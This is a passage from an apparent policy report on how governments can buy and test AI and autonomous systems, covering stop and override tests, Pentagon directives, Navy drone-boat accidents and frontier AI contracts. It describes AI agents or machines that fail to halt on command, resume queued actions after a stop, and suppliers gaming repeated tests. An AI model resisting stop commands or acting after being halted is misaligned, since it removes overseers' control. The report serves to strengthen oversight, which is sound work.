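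*In the wake of Hegseth’s software memo, experts eye further change* (Albon, 2025) reported that many people saw the memo as a first step towards reforming how the Pentagon funds and tests software. The pathway has changed little since. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, showed no replacement for Instruction 5000.87 by June 2026. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September still relies on Instruction 5000.87.

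### Where a stop test could block a release

A civilian agency could borrow the pathway's methods for its own AI purchases. The benefits agency could introduce a stop requirement at several points in the cycle:

| Point in the cycle | Who decides | Effect of a stop requirement |
|---|---|---|
| User agreement | Sponsor and program manager | Names an engineer who must approve every release |
| Acceptance criteria for a feature | Developers and users | The stop function stays unfinished until it meets the threshold |
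| Automated tests | Program office, through the test strategy | A version that fails the stop test cannot go live |
| Decision to deploy | The official named in the user agreement | No release without a passing result for that exact version |
| Value assessment | Sponsor and users | Too late to block the release, but can influence later funding |

The automated test and the decision to deploy are the most useful because they recur with every release. They also complement each other, since a machine can run the test hundreds of times overnight and the person deciding whether to deploy can notice that the test no longer resembles real use.

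Without an explicit rule, a failed stop test would probably end up in the backlog, the programme's ranked list of work. Instruction 5000.87 directs programmes to record defects there and address them in future releases. This is sensible for a slow search page, but deferring the repair of a stop function resembles the management plan that let Queensland's payroll system go live with serious defects. Users may also rank the repair low, because a faster agent helps them every day and they may never have needed to stop it.

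Automation creates a problem by making failed tests easy to rerun. A version of the agent that fails to stop 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. If the supplier keeps resubmitting that version and reports only the last result, the version has a slightly better than even chance of passing the 300-run test within 14 attempts. The agency should therefore keep the results of every attempt and require a documented repair before a retest.

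The supplier may also lose little money when an agency blocks a release. Under agile contracts, agencies often pay for a team's time, so the supplier can keep billing while the release is blocked, much as Boeing did on SBInet. An agency that pays for time could hold back part of each month's fee until the current version passes.

### Guidance for AI on the pathway

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the pathway gives program offices enough guidance to buy AI well. They invented two programs, one for an AI system that recommends targets to a human operator and one for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They took both through the planning phase, using 20 policy and guidance documents that a program office might have to consult. For each of five concerns, including testing and human oversight,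 they judged whether the guidance was explicit, partial or absent. The flight planner served as a control, since a gap that affected both programs would not be specific to AI.

Lugo and Davis concluded that the pathway was a workable basis for testing and releasing AI in small steps. But the specific controls for human oversight, the origin of data and the management of models over time were scattered across supplementary documents. The plans and reviews that programmes have to complete did not include these controls, so each office had to interpret the guidance for itself. Lugo and Davis recommended an AI branch of the pathway.

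Their method tests documents rather than programmes and depends on the judgement of two researchers. A capable office might fill the gaps without trouble. Still, the result is consistent with the table above, in which almost every entry is optional for a programme.

The Pentagon has since added a firmer requirement. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on September 8, requires the services and defence agencies to set measurable performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring them in operation. A programme could make "halts within five seconds" one of its benchmarks, and failing it would then be a reason to hold the release.

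The same instruction calls for continuous testing instead of a single final check. The two rules are compatible if an automated check can halt a deployment at any time. But a programme in a hurry could cite the rule on continuous testing to justify releasing a version now and fixing its stop function later. Programmes also choose their own benchmarks, subject to Pentagon policy and industry standards, and speed or accuracy will often seem more urgent to them than control.

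The instruction also requires contracts to give the government access to suppliers' performance data, which mostly concerns how quickly teams deliver software and how much value it provides. An agency copying this term should add the logs of its stop and override tests.

Much of the new guidance concerns using AI to write software. Programmes must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", review it for security flaws and subtle bugs, and test it about as rigorously as code written by people. A human must approve any AI-generated change to a security-critical or safety-critical function. Programmes must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that developers remain fully accountable for the result.

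These rules matter for a stop function because the same AI tool could write both the function and its test. If the tool implemented "stop" incorrectly, for example by halting new payments but not those already in progress, the test could contain the same error, and the agent would pass. The review requirement also covers AI-generated tests, which should help. But human approval is mandatory only for critical functions, so the contract should classify the stop function as critical.

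### Project Maven's early contracts

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses machine learning and computer vision to search imagery for potential targets, which people then assess. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, now runs it. Maven's officials use agile development, with weekly planning meetings and 90-day cycles.

Maven is one of the cases in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026). GAO studied 13 AI purchases in depth: four each at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs (VA), and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. It analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved, as well as officials at the Commerce Department, including its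 standards institute, NIST. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so the study cannot show how common each problem is. Much of the evidence is officials' own accounts.

NGA officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They later found that they could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliverables that agile development needed. A buyer who wants to reject a deliverable has to point to a requirement it fails to meet. The officials then added more precise AI requirements to later contracts. At the time of GAO's review, they were adding metrics and model performance requirements before awarding the next contracts.

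The early approach had some advantages. Maven awarded relatively small contracts to several AI suppliers so that it could test their products before making larger commitments. At that stage, officials may not have known enough to set a sensible threshold for a model's performance, and a wrong one could have excluded a useful product. The mistake was probably keeping the loose terms in contracts for regular deliveries. An experimental contract can omit a performance threshold and still require the supplier to deliver a working version and its test results each week.

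Like the benefits agent, Maven would need a separate override test, because more metrics on model performance would not automatically make it easier to control. In the test, analysts would work at realistic speed on images that include planted errors.

### Other agencies' purchases

Other agencies in GAO's study had different reasons for losing the chance to test. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought generative AI to help local communities write plans to reduce disaster risks. Its officials could not meet their deadlines with a new contract, so they used an existing one, which limited the AI terms they could add. They therefore could not require the supplier to run tests after the award to improve the planning features. FEMA had retired the system by February 2026.

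The government increasingly prefers to buy through existing contracts. An agency that orders under someone else's contract gets the product sooner, but may have to accept test terms written without AI in mind. Before ordering, the benefits agency should check whether it can add a test of whether the system can be stopped, and use a different contract if it cannot.

While buying software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, GSA received a chatbot that the supplier had offered as an extra. GSA had no requirement for a chatbot, so it had no criterion for judging it. A contracting officer who found the maintenance software satisfactory would have had little reason to reject the delivery, whatever the chatbot did. The risk would be greater if a supplier added an agent that could take actions. A contract could provide that any AI function outside the requirements stays switched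 off until it passes a test that the agency has defined.

The VA's Automated Decision Support system is the closest of the 13 to the invented benefits agent, because it uses machine learning to help assess veterans' claims. Officials there struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical experts. They also found the department's standard contract language for AI outdated and its security terms too weak to protect veterans' information. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed reported limited access to experts. Writing a good stop test takes someone who understands both the software and the claims process, and an agency without such a person may end up using the supplier's test.

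NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. This is a serious obstacle for an agency that wants to measure a model's general reliability, but less of one for a stop test, which only has to fit one system doing one job. An agency can measure the time between a stop command and the system's last action without an agreed theory of how to evaluate AI.

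GSA took a more systematic approach with USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models. It was testing the models' reliability before awarding multi-year contracts, and repeating performance tests over time to see whether new versions were worth their often much higher prices. The same test setup could check whether each new version still stops on command. GSA also reused contract terms that had worked in earlier AI purchases.

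Such reuse was mostly a matter of luck, because none of the four agencies systematically recorded lessons from its AI purchases. VA retired a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because it decided the system did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. Officials recorded no lessons, although VA had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. At FEMA, staff noticed that a model for assessing storm and flood damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the supplier but kept no record of the problem. FEMA then extended its use of the supplier for another year, before reporting in February 2026 that it had retired the system.

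The White House's purchasing guidance, OMB memorandum M-25-22, calls on agencies to share such knowledge through a GSA repository. Officials at the four agencies said they were not prepared to do so because their policies did not require them to collect it. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed. Until those policies change, a programme that discovers a gap in its stop test will probably fix its own contract, and the next programme will have to find the same gap. Officials told GAO that they had to work out on their own how to buy AI and would welcome contract terms that other agencies had already checked.

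### Small refusals and gradual change

The best argument for frequent releases is that users find faults while the faults are still cheap to fix. Under the pathway, the users of SBInet and the Queensland payroll would have seen working software much earlier, and the buyers could have corrected muddled requirements during development. VA retired its suicide-prevention tool before it entered production. Although VA was not using the pathway, this is the kind of small failure the pathway is meant to allow.

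Frequent releases also make refusal easier. Refused software does not pile up as the F-35s did, and the agency can usually keep using the previous version. This advantage disappears if the old version has a security flaw that only the new one fixes, or if the supplier hosts the model and withdraws the old version. It is also missing for the first release, when the agency can only return to its old process.

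However, a buyer can give up control gradually without ever deciding to. Suppose supervisors at the benefits agency have 60 seconds to override each of the agent's decisions, and each release cuts that time by 10% to speed up payments. No single cut seems worth disputing, but after 20 releases supervisors have about seven seconds, which nobody would have approved at the start. Users might even welcome each change, because claimants get their money sooner.

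Comparing each release only with the previous one would never catch this, and an annual value assessment might record it as an improvement. A fixed 30-second minimum in the contract would have blocked the seventh release. The agency could still lower the minimum, but an official would have to sign the change and explain why supervisors needed less time.

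## Off switches in autonomous weapons and Navy drone boats

Interruptibility is a physical safety requirement for machines that move. A speedboat that ignores a stop command can kill somebody, while an AI agent that ignores one may send payments that the agency has to recover later. The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and the current version covers how people switch them off.

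### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 sets the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons. Its latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some of these weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

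The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it leaves "appropriate" undefined. Other requirements are more concrete:

- A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.
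- Its controls must give operators transparent feedback on the system's status and show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.
- Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.
- If the weapon uses AI, the department must be able to disengage or deactivate it when it shows unintended behaviour.

The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit. Together these requirements come close to requiring controllability, but they set no numerical limits, so a well-written manual might count as a "clear procedure" even if the switch it describes takes a minute to work.

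Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them before fielding. The second review checks the deactivation procedures. Some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles are exempt. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but not the directive's testing requirements. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

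Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the review accomplishes. In 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the review, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department had shared little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

### From the directive to a contract

Directive 3000.09 binds the military services, the defence agencies and the rest of the department, but not suppliers such as boatbuilders. If a supplier delivers a weapon that nobody can deactivate, the government can reject it only if the contract required an off switch.

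Someone therefore has to turn the policy into testable requirements. The directive gives part of this job to the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. The under secretary also works with the department's chief AI officer on testable requirements for its AI principles, which include the ability to deactivate a system.

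If the Navy is buying an armed drone boat, the specification for its off switch should start with stopping distance, because the boat has to stop before it hits something. A boat moving at speed *v* travels *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) before stopping, where *t* is the delay before a stop command takes effect and *a* is the rate at which the boat then slows. Suppose the delay is two seconds and the boat slows at 2 metres per second squared. At 30 knots, or about 15 metres a second, it travels about 90 metres before stopping. A five-second delay raises that to about 137 metres. At 10 knots with the two-second delay, it travels about 17 metres. With these invented figures, the specification might require the boat to stop within 100 metres from its top speed of 30 knots, with its engine out of gear and its weapons unable to fire.

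The test plan would then specify the operator's distance, the roughness of the sea and the amount of interference on the radio link. The contract would need the same terms on evidence and failure as the benefits agent's contract.

The rule on time and area must also be made testable, because a test cannot measure a commander's intentions directly. The contract could require a control that lets the operator draw a boundary on a chart and set an end time. Testers would place a target just outside the boundary, and in other runs let the time expire halfway through an engagement. The boat would pass if it held fire or prompted the operator for instructions.

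The directive also requires tests after later changes to a weapon system, to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. Unless the contract requires the supplier to support those tests, the Navy may have to negotiate a price for each one.

### The directive's status in December 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* noted that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was still pending in late July, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The deadline was September 3. No new version appears to have been published by early December, although the Pentagon could have issued one without making it public.

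The memorandum's own definition of controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is weaker than a stop requirement because it sets no time limit and doesn't require a safe state. For example, a crew that watched a boat crash and then sent a repair team would arguably meet the definition.

The memorandum also requires national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An off switch that the supplier can operate remotely would violate this policy. In a stop test, the supplier's staff should therefore try to halt or restart the system without permission, and those attempts should fail.

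A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Secretary Hegseth in a letter how the department would reduce the risks of a rapid update if a revision compressed testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). A defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may describe current practice, but the 2023 text allows weapons that choose and attack targets with no further human input. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried than Gallego because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys.

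The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS reported that the bill would also require the defence department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety testing. Incident reports would help buyers learn which stop functions had failed, but each contract would still need to specify its own stopping distance.

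### Testable requirements for AI

Nobody can test a modern AI model in every situation it might encounter, and testers struggle to generalise from any one test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government teams that test systems during development, attributes these problems to how the models behave and how they are built. A model's output can be unpredictable and sensitive to small changes in its input, some models have billions of parameters with no straightforward meaning, and developers change these systems quickly.

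The guidebook recommends that testers join a project early, while developers are still refining the model. It also recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking that a design has a certain property. Finally, it advises testers to study how people and the machine work together, including whether operators trust the machine too much or too little.

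Under the guidebook's standard, a requirement must be testable in principle, and the test team must also be able to develop a viable test programme for it. "The boat behaves safely" would fail this standard. "The boat stops under any jamming" is testable in principle, but nobody could stage every kind of jamming, so the contract would have to list the kinds that count. "The boat stops within 100 metres of a command given at 30 knots" would meet the standard if the Navy had a stretch of empty water and a way to record positions.

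The guidebook describes older forms of AI, programs that follow rules written by people, as "just software", to which standard software tests apply. This is encouraging for off switches, which do not need machine learning. Engineers can build an off switch as a small piece of ordinary code, or as a relay that cuts the engine, and keep it separate from the model that steers. Testers could then examine it far more thoroughly than the model, and might even prove that no command from the model can restart the engine after a stop.

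A contract should require this separation. The benefits agency could do the same by putting its stop function in the program that sends payments to the bank, where the language model cannot interfere with it.

### The drone boat accidents

In July 2025 the Navy held a test off California to showcase the Pentagon's top autonomous drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to an August 2025 report by Reuters, which obtained videos. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) described the second boat approaching at high speed and apparently continuing on its course afterwards.

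Weeks earlier, in a separate Navy test, a support boat was towing another BlackSea drone boat when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. Rescuers reached the captain, who declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that faulty software and human error together caused both accidents, and that one problem was that the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software did not communicate properly. This account comes from a single anonymous source, and the Navy and both builders declined to comment. Reuters did not report whether anyone had sent a stop command to either boat, so the stop functions may have failed, or the operators may not have had time to use them.

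In April the Navy unit buying the boats had announced a successful demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's vessels, calling it "a major step forward". As with the benefits agent's stop button, a successful demonstration is little evidence of how the software will behave when a boat is on a tow line or another boat has stalled in its path.

After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, according to two of Reuters' sources. L3Harris, one of the companies providing autonomy software for some of the boats, said it stood behind the product's safety. The Pentagon did not explain the pause, and Reuters did not report that L3Harris's software had caused either accident.

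Pausing a contract puts pressure on a supplier, but this pause came after someone had already gone into the water. A pause also doesn't show the supplier what to fix, whereas a failed acceptance test would. The timing also mattered for cost. The Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was producing dozens of boats a month, so any fault in a shared design could already have been in many hulls.

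The Navy could have run its tests in a safer order by requiring each type of boat to pass a stop test in empty water before towing one behind a crewed boat or running several together. This is true even though the Navy can fairly reply that tests exist to find faults and that a collision off California is better than one in a war.

The directive may not have required such a test. It excludes unarmed platforms, and Reuters did not report whether the boats carried weapons. Its definition of fielding also leaves out tests, exercises and experiments, so the review before fielding would have come too late. Even an unarmed drone boat can capsize another vessel, so the contract for any machine of that size and speed should include a stop requirement.

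### What a stop test would have had to cover

The reported causes suggest five situations that a test before delivery should have included.

| Situation | What testers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| A boat stalls | Disable one boat without warning while another approaches | An operator notices and stops the second boat at a safe distance |
| A boat is under tow | Send it old and mistaken commands, with no people nearby | Its propeller never turns |
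| A link fails | Cut the connection between the autonomy software and the engine controls at full speed | The boat slows and stops within the set distance |
| Software restarts | Reboot the software and restore the link after a stop | The boat stays stopped until an authorised person releases it |
| Several suppliers' boats operate together | Give one stop command to all of them | Every boat stops, and the operator's screen confirms each one |

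The first test partly measures attention. Officials were busy with the stalled boat during the collision, so the test should use ordinary sailors who have another problem to solve at the same time. A switch that works in half a second is little help if the operator takes twenty seconds to notice the danger. The directive addresses this by requiring feedback on system status, and testers could measure the delay by timing the operator from the moment the first boat stalls.

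In the towing accident, the person in danger was in another boat. A drone boat's remote operator may not see that a tow line has tightened. The drone boat should therefore also have a physical switch that the towing crew can reach, or one that they carry, and the switch should disconnect the engine whatever the software commands.

A system also has to stay stopped. If a command sent before the stop is still queued, the boat may carry it out when the connection returns. The benefits agent could fail in the same way, halting on command and then sending 200 queued payments when its network recovers.

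Stopping isn't always safe, either. The first boat in the collision had stopped and become an obstacle. The contract needs to define a safe state for each setting, which for a boat in traffic might mean drifting with its lights on and broadcasting its position. In combat, if every boat stops when it loses its radio link, an enemy can halt the whole fleet by jamming the links. The contract could let a commander choose a different response for combat, such as withdrawing to a set point without firing, and require the boat to record who chose it. In tests, in harbour and under tow, a lost link should always stop the engine.

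If one company builds the hull and another writes the autonomy software, each product can pass its own tests while the assembled boat fails. The suppliers then blame each other, and the government may have no grounds for rejecting either product. The hull contract could require the engine to shut down when a particular wire loses power, regardless of other commands. The software contract could require the program to cut that power on a stop command and whenever it loses contact with the operator. Testers could then tell which product had failed by checking whether the wire still had power. Both contracts should also make final acceptance depend on a test of the assembled boat, repeated whenever either supplier changes its software.

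The Pentagon has since begun to bring such purchases together. In summer 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, intended to address an acquisition system that lags behind technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). An internal memo has set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single manager could put matching stop requirements into the hull and software contracts, but could also come under more pressure to deliver boats quickly.

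### Fewer independent testers

Under the directive, the operational test office, DOT&E, oversees the development of standards for realistic testing and approves test plans for the largest programmes and others on its list. It also directs data collection and some of the retesting after a weapon changes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He justified the cut in his memo by saying that some of the office's functions were redundant, were not required by law and hindered the swift delivery of weapons.

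Even after the cut to DOT&E, the directive requires the services to test their own autonomous weapons rigorously, whichever procedure they use to buy them. But the services also want those weapons on schedule, and with a smaller DOT&E, fewer people outside the services can notice if a stop test used only one boat, in flat water, with an operator who knew the command was coming.

### Procurement as a way to govern military AI

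The loss of independent testers goes against the advice in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that governments' legal obligations and policy commitments on military AI require buyers to keep an independent ability to test suppliers' claims. They also want militaries to write "explicit, testable and contractable" requirements before inviting bids, because principles are harder to add later. The contract then sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for particular failures.

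Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. A published stopping distance, for example, would let a boatbuilder design for it from the start. Their study drew on documents, interviews and a closed workshop. They found it difficult to establish how governments apply their commitments when buying AI, so their case for procurement is mostly about what it could achieve. They acknowledge that buyers may lack the technical knowledge to assess a supplier's claims.

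Anke Allenhöfer makes a similar case in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). Early in a weapon's design, engineers make many of the choices that determine whether people can control it, and changing those choices later is expensive. A buyer that states its requirements before awarding the contract can still influence those choices. Allenhöfer, lead counsel at a defence technology company, would also have contracts oblige manufacturers to undergo repeated legal reviews as a weapon changes and to make any modifications the reviews require.

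Allenhöfer would make compliance with the law of war, broken down into criteria that a buyer can verify, a condition of bidding. Bidders would earn extra points for qualities such as explainability, robustness and auditability. The points would reward companies that invest in these qualities, but they are a poor way to secure auditability, because a company with weak logs could make up the lost points with a lower price or a faster boat. The buyer should set a minimum for auditability that every bidder has to meet, as it should for stopping, and give points only for exceeding it.

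### The cost of delay

The most serious objection to acceptance testing for military AI is that soldiers can die while a weapon that would have protected them is awaiting tests. This objection is strongest for defences against drones, which troops may need immediately. The Pentagon usually emphasises speed. In October 2026, a spokesperson for its counter-drone task force said the group would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" when facing a fast-moving threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The department's January 2026 AI strategy reflects the same reasoning.

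A rough calculation shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose a new defence would save two lives a month and a stop test would delay it by 15 days, so that one more person would die on average. If one system in 20 has a dangerous fault that the test would find, the test saves lives overall only if each such fault would otherwise have killed more than 20 people, and many faults would not. But if the Navy or Army ran the test while crews were training, so that it added only two days, the test would save lives overall if each fault would otherwise have killed about three people.

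The length of the delay therefore matters a great deal. A stop test can be short because it doesn't have to establish whether a weapon identifies targets well, which may take months. The calculation also has to include the people who work near the machine, such as the captain of the support boat.

Some faults appear only in use, which is another reason to send equipment out early. Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats can and cannot do. If the Navy kept a boat away from crewed vessels and left its weapons unloaded, it could learn much of this before the boat had passed every test.

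In an emergency, commanders may reasonably decide to use a system that has not passed its stop test. The directive's waiver for urgent need has no stated end date, but a waiver in a contract should have one. The contract could let a named senior official postpone the test for 30 days at a time, and the supplier would still have to pass it before receiving full payment.

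## The Pentagon's agreements with frontier AI companies

A supplier has to pass a stop test before receiving full payment only if the contract requires it. Standard clauses fill some of the gaps in ordinary federal contracts, but they did not apply to the agreements that the Pentagon made in 2025 with four frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Within a year, the Pentagon had declared one of the four, Anthropic, a risk to its supply chain. Their dispute over control was mainly about whether a company could limit how the military used its model, and much less about whether troops could stop or override the model.

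### Terms that exist only if negotiated

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received an award with a ceiling of $200 million, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement, and HigherGov, a contracts database, lists OpenAI's award as the same type of agreement.

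The Pentagon can use these agreements for research, prototypes and some production. They are not subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's acceptance rules or to the Contract Disputes Act, which normally gives suppliers a process for pursuing claims against the government. Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that such an agreement includes dispute procedures, termination rights and remedies only if the parties negotiated them. The parties may copy the ordinary rules but do not have to.

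This freedom could help a buyer that wants a stop test. An agency that buys a commercial product under the regulation has limited power to impose terms that are not customary in the market, and it starts from the supplier's usage policy. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, notes that agencies can use other transaction agreements to secure broad rights and suppliers can use them to embed restrictions. A Pentagon official could therefore have asked each of the four companies for a timed stop, a planted-error test of the override and a full set of logs. If the official forgot to ask, there was no standard clause to rely on.

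The agreement with the model's developer may also be the wrong place to require a stop test. Anthropic's model Claude reached classified networks through a system built by Palantir, another defence supplier. Palantir's software controls what the model can access and do, so the test would have to cover Claude and that software together, and Palantir's contract would have to require it.

The money gave the Pentagon some leverage. HigherGov lists the potential value of OpenAI's award as $1,999,999, about 1% of the $200 million that the Pentagon announced. The $200 million was a ceiling on spending, and the rest of it probably depended on later orders, which the Pentagon could have tied to test results.

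### What the companies agreed to deliver

More than 400 pages of contract papers became public in September 2026, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes them. The news site had sued with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the government redacted many of the pages heavily. The four companies agreed to provide

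- prototypes of AI tools for uses that include logistics, intelligence and "warfighting",
- access to their best language models,
- briefings on how well the models perform and what they may soon be able to do,
- training seminars and tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations, and
- "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers that coming models might pose.

Most of these deliverables set requirements that are hard for a company to fail. A briefing counts as delivered once the company has given it, regardless of its quality. The risk forecasts could have had a real acceptance criterion, because a company can state in advance how likely its next model is to show a particular fault, and the Pentagon can later check whether the forecast was accurate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that such forecasts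 have so far included little evidence. She also thought that companies had a conflict of interest in reporting on the risks of their own products.

OpenAI's contract documents describe testing as a service that the company performs. A later version of its agreement lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" of special models for national security. The Intercept reported no thresholds, acceptance procedure or right to reject a model in any of the four agreements. The agreements could still contain such terms, because the government redacted the descriptions of deliverables added in later versions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

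A February 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement contains a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The section might set out how operators can stop the system, or it might cover only administrative details, such as who attends a monthly meeting. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks, which might contain one.

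The same amendment lets OpenAI place its engineers inside the military, including at combatant commands, to help personnel use the system. This could speed up repairs, but the Post Office's experience with Horizon suggests it could also make the system harder to audit, unless the engineers work under their own accounts and the logs separate their actions from those of soldiers.

The Pentagon tests models before using them, at least in Anthropic's case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) relied on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before it enters operational use. They test its security and compare its answers to realistic prompts with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these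 evaluations. They provide a useful independent check on what a model writes, which is different from testing whether an agent will halt mid-task when ordered to.

Critics doubted that the testing was thorough enough. Khlaaf said in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the pace of the four contracts allowed. In a March 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) accused the department of disregarding legal oversight and meaningful testing in its new AI strategy.

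### "Minimal refusal rates"

A version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003 defined the special national security models partly by their "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A separate document shows that OpenAI agreed to a version with that number on February 6, 2026.

OpenAI denies that it accepted the wording. Its spokesperson said the released document appeared to be an earlier draft, and that the company rejected the language and the department agreed to remove it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and then said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow. A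 Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI. The signed agreement of February 27 has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all of that section's text. OpenAI's denial may well be right, and publishing the section would probably settle the matter.

The phrase would make a poor acceptance criterion, whoever wrote it. "Minimal" sets no threshold, and a refusal rate means little without a list of the requests. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 requests, of which 900 are lawful and properly authorised and 100 break the department's own rules. A model that refuses exactly those 100 has a refusal rate of 10%, so it would score worse than a model that obeys every request and has a rate of zero. The contract should set one limit for wrongly refusing permitted requests and another for wrongly carrying out forbidden ones.

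### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for military users had always barred two uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not at first treat these terms as a security problem, and it gave the company a top-secret facility clearance while they were in force. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those two.

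In his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services. He ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in these contracts within 180 days and to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The General Services Administration later proposed a similar rule for civilian purchases.

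Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data on Americans. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

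Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced that no military supplier could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3 under two statutes.

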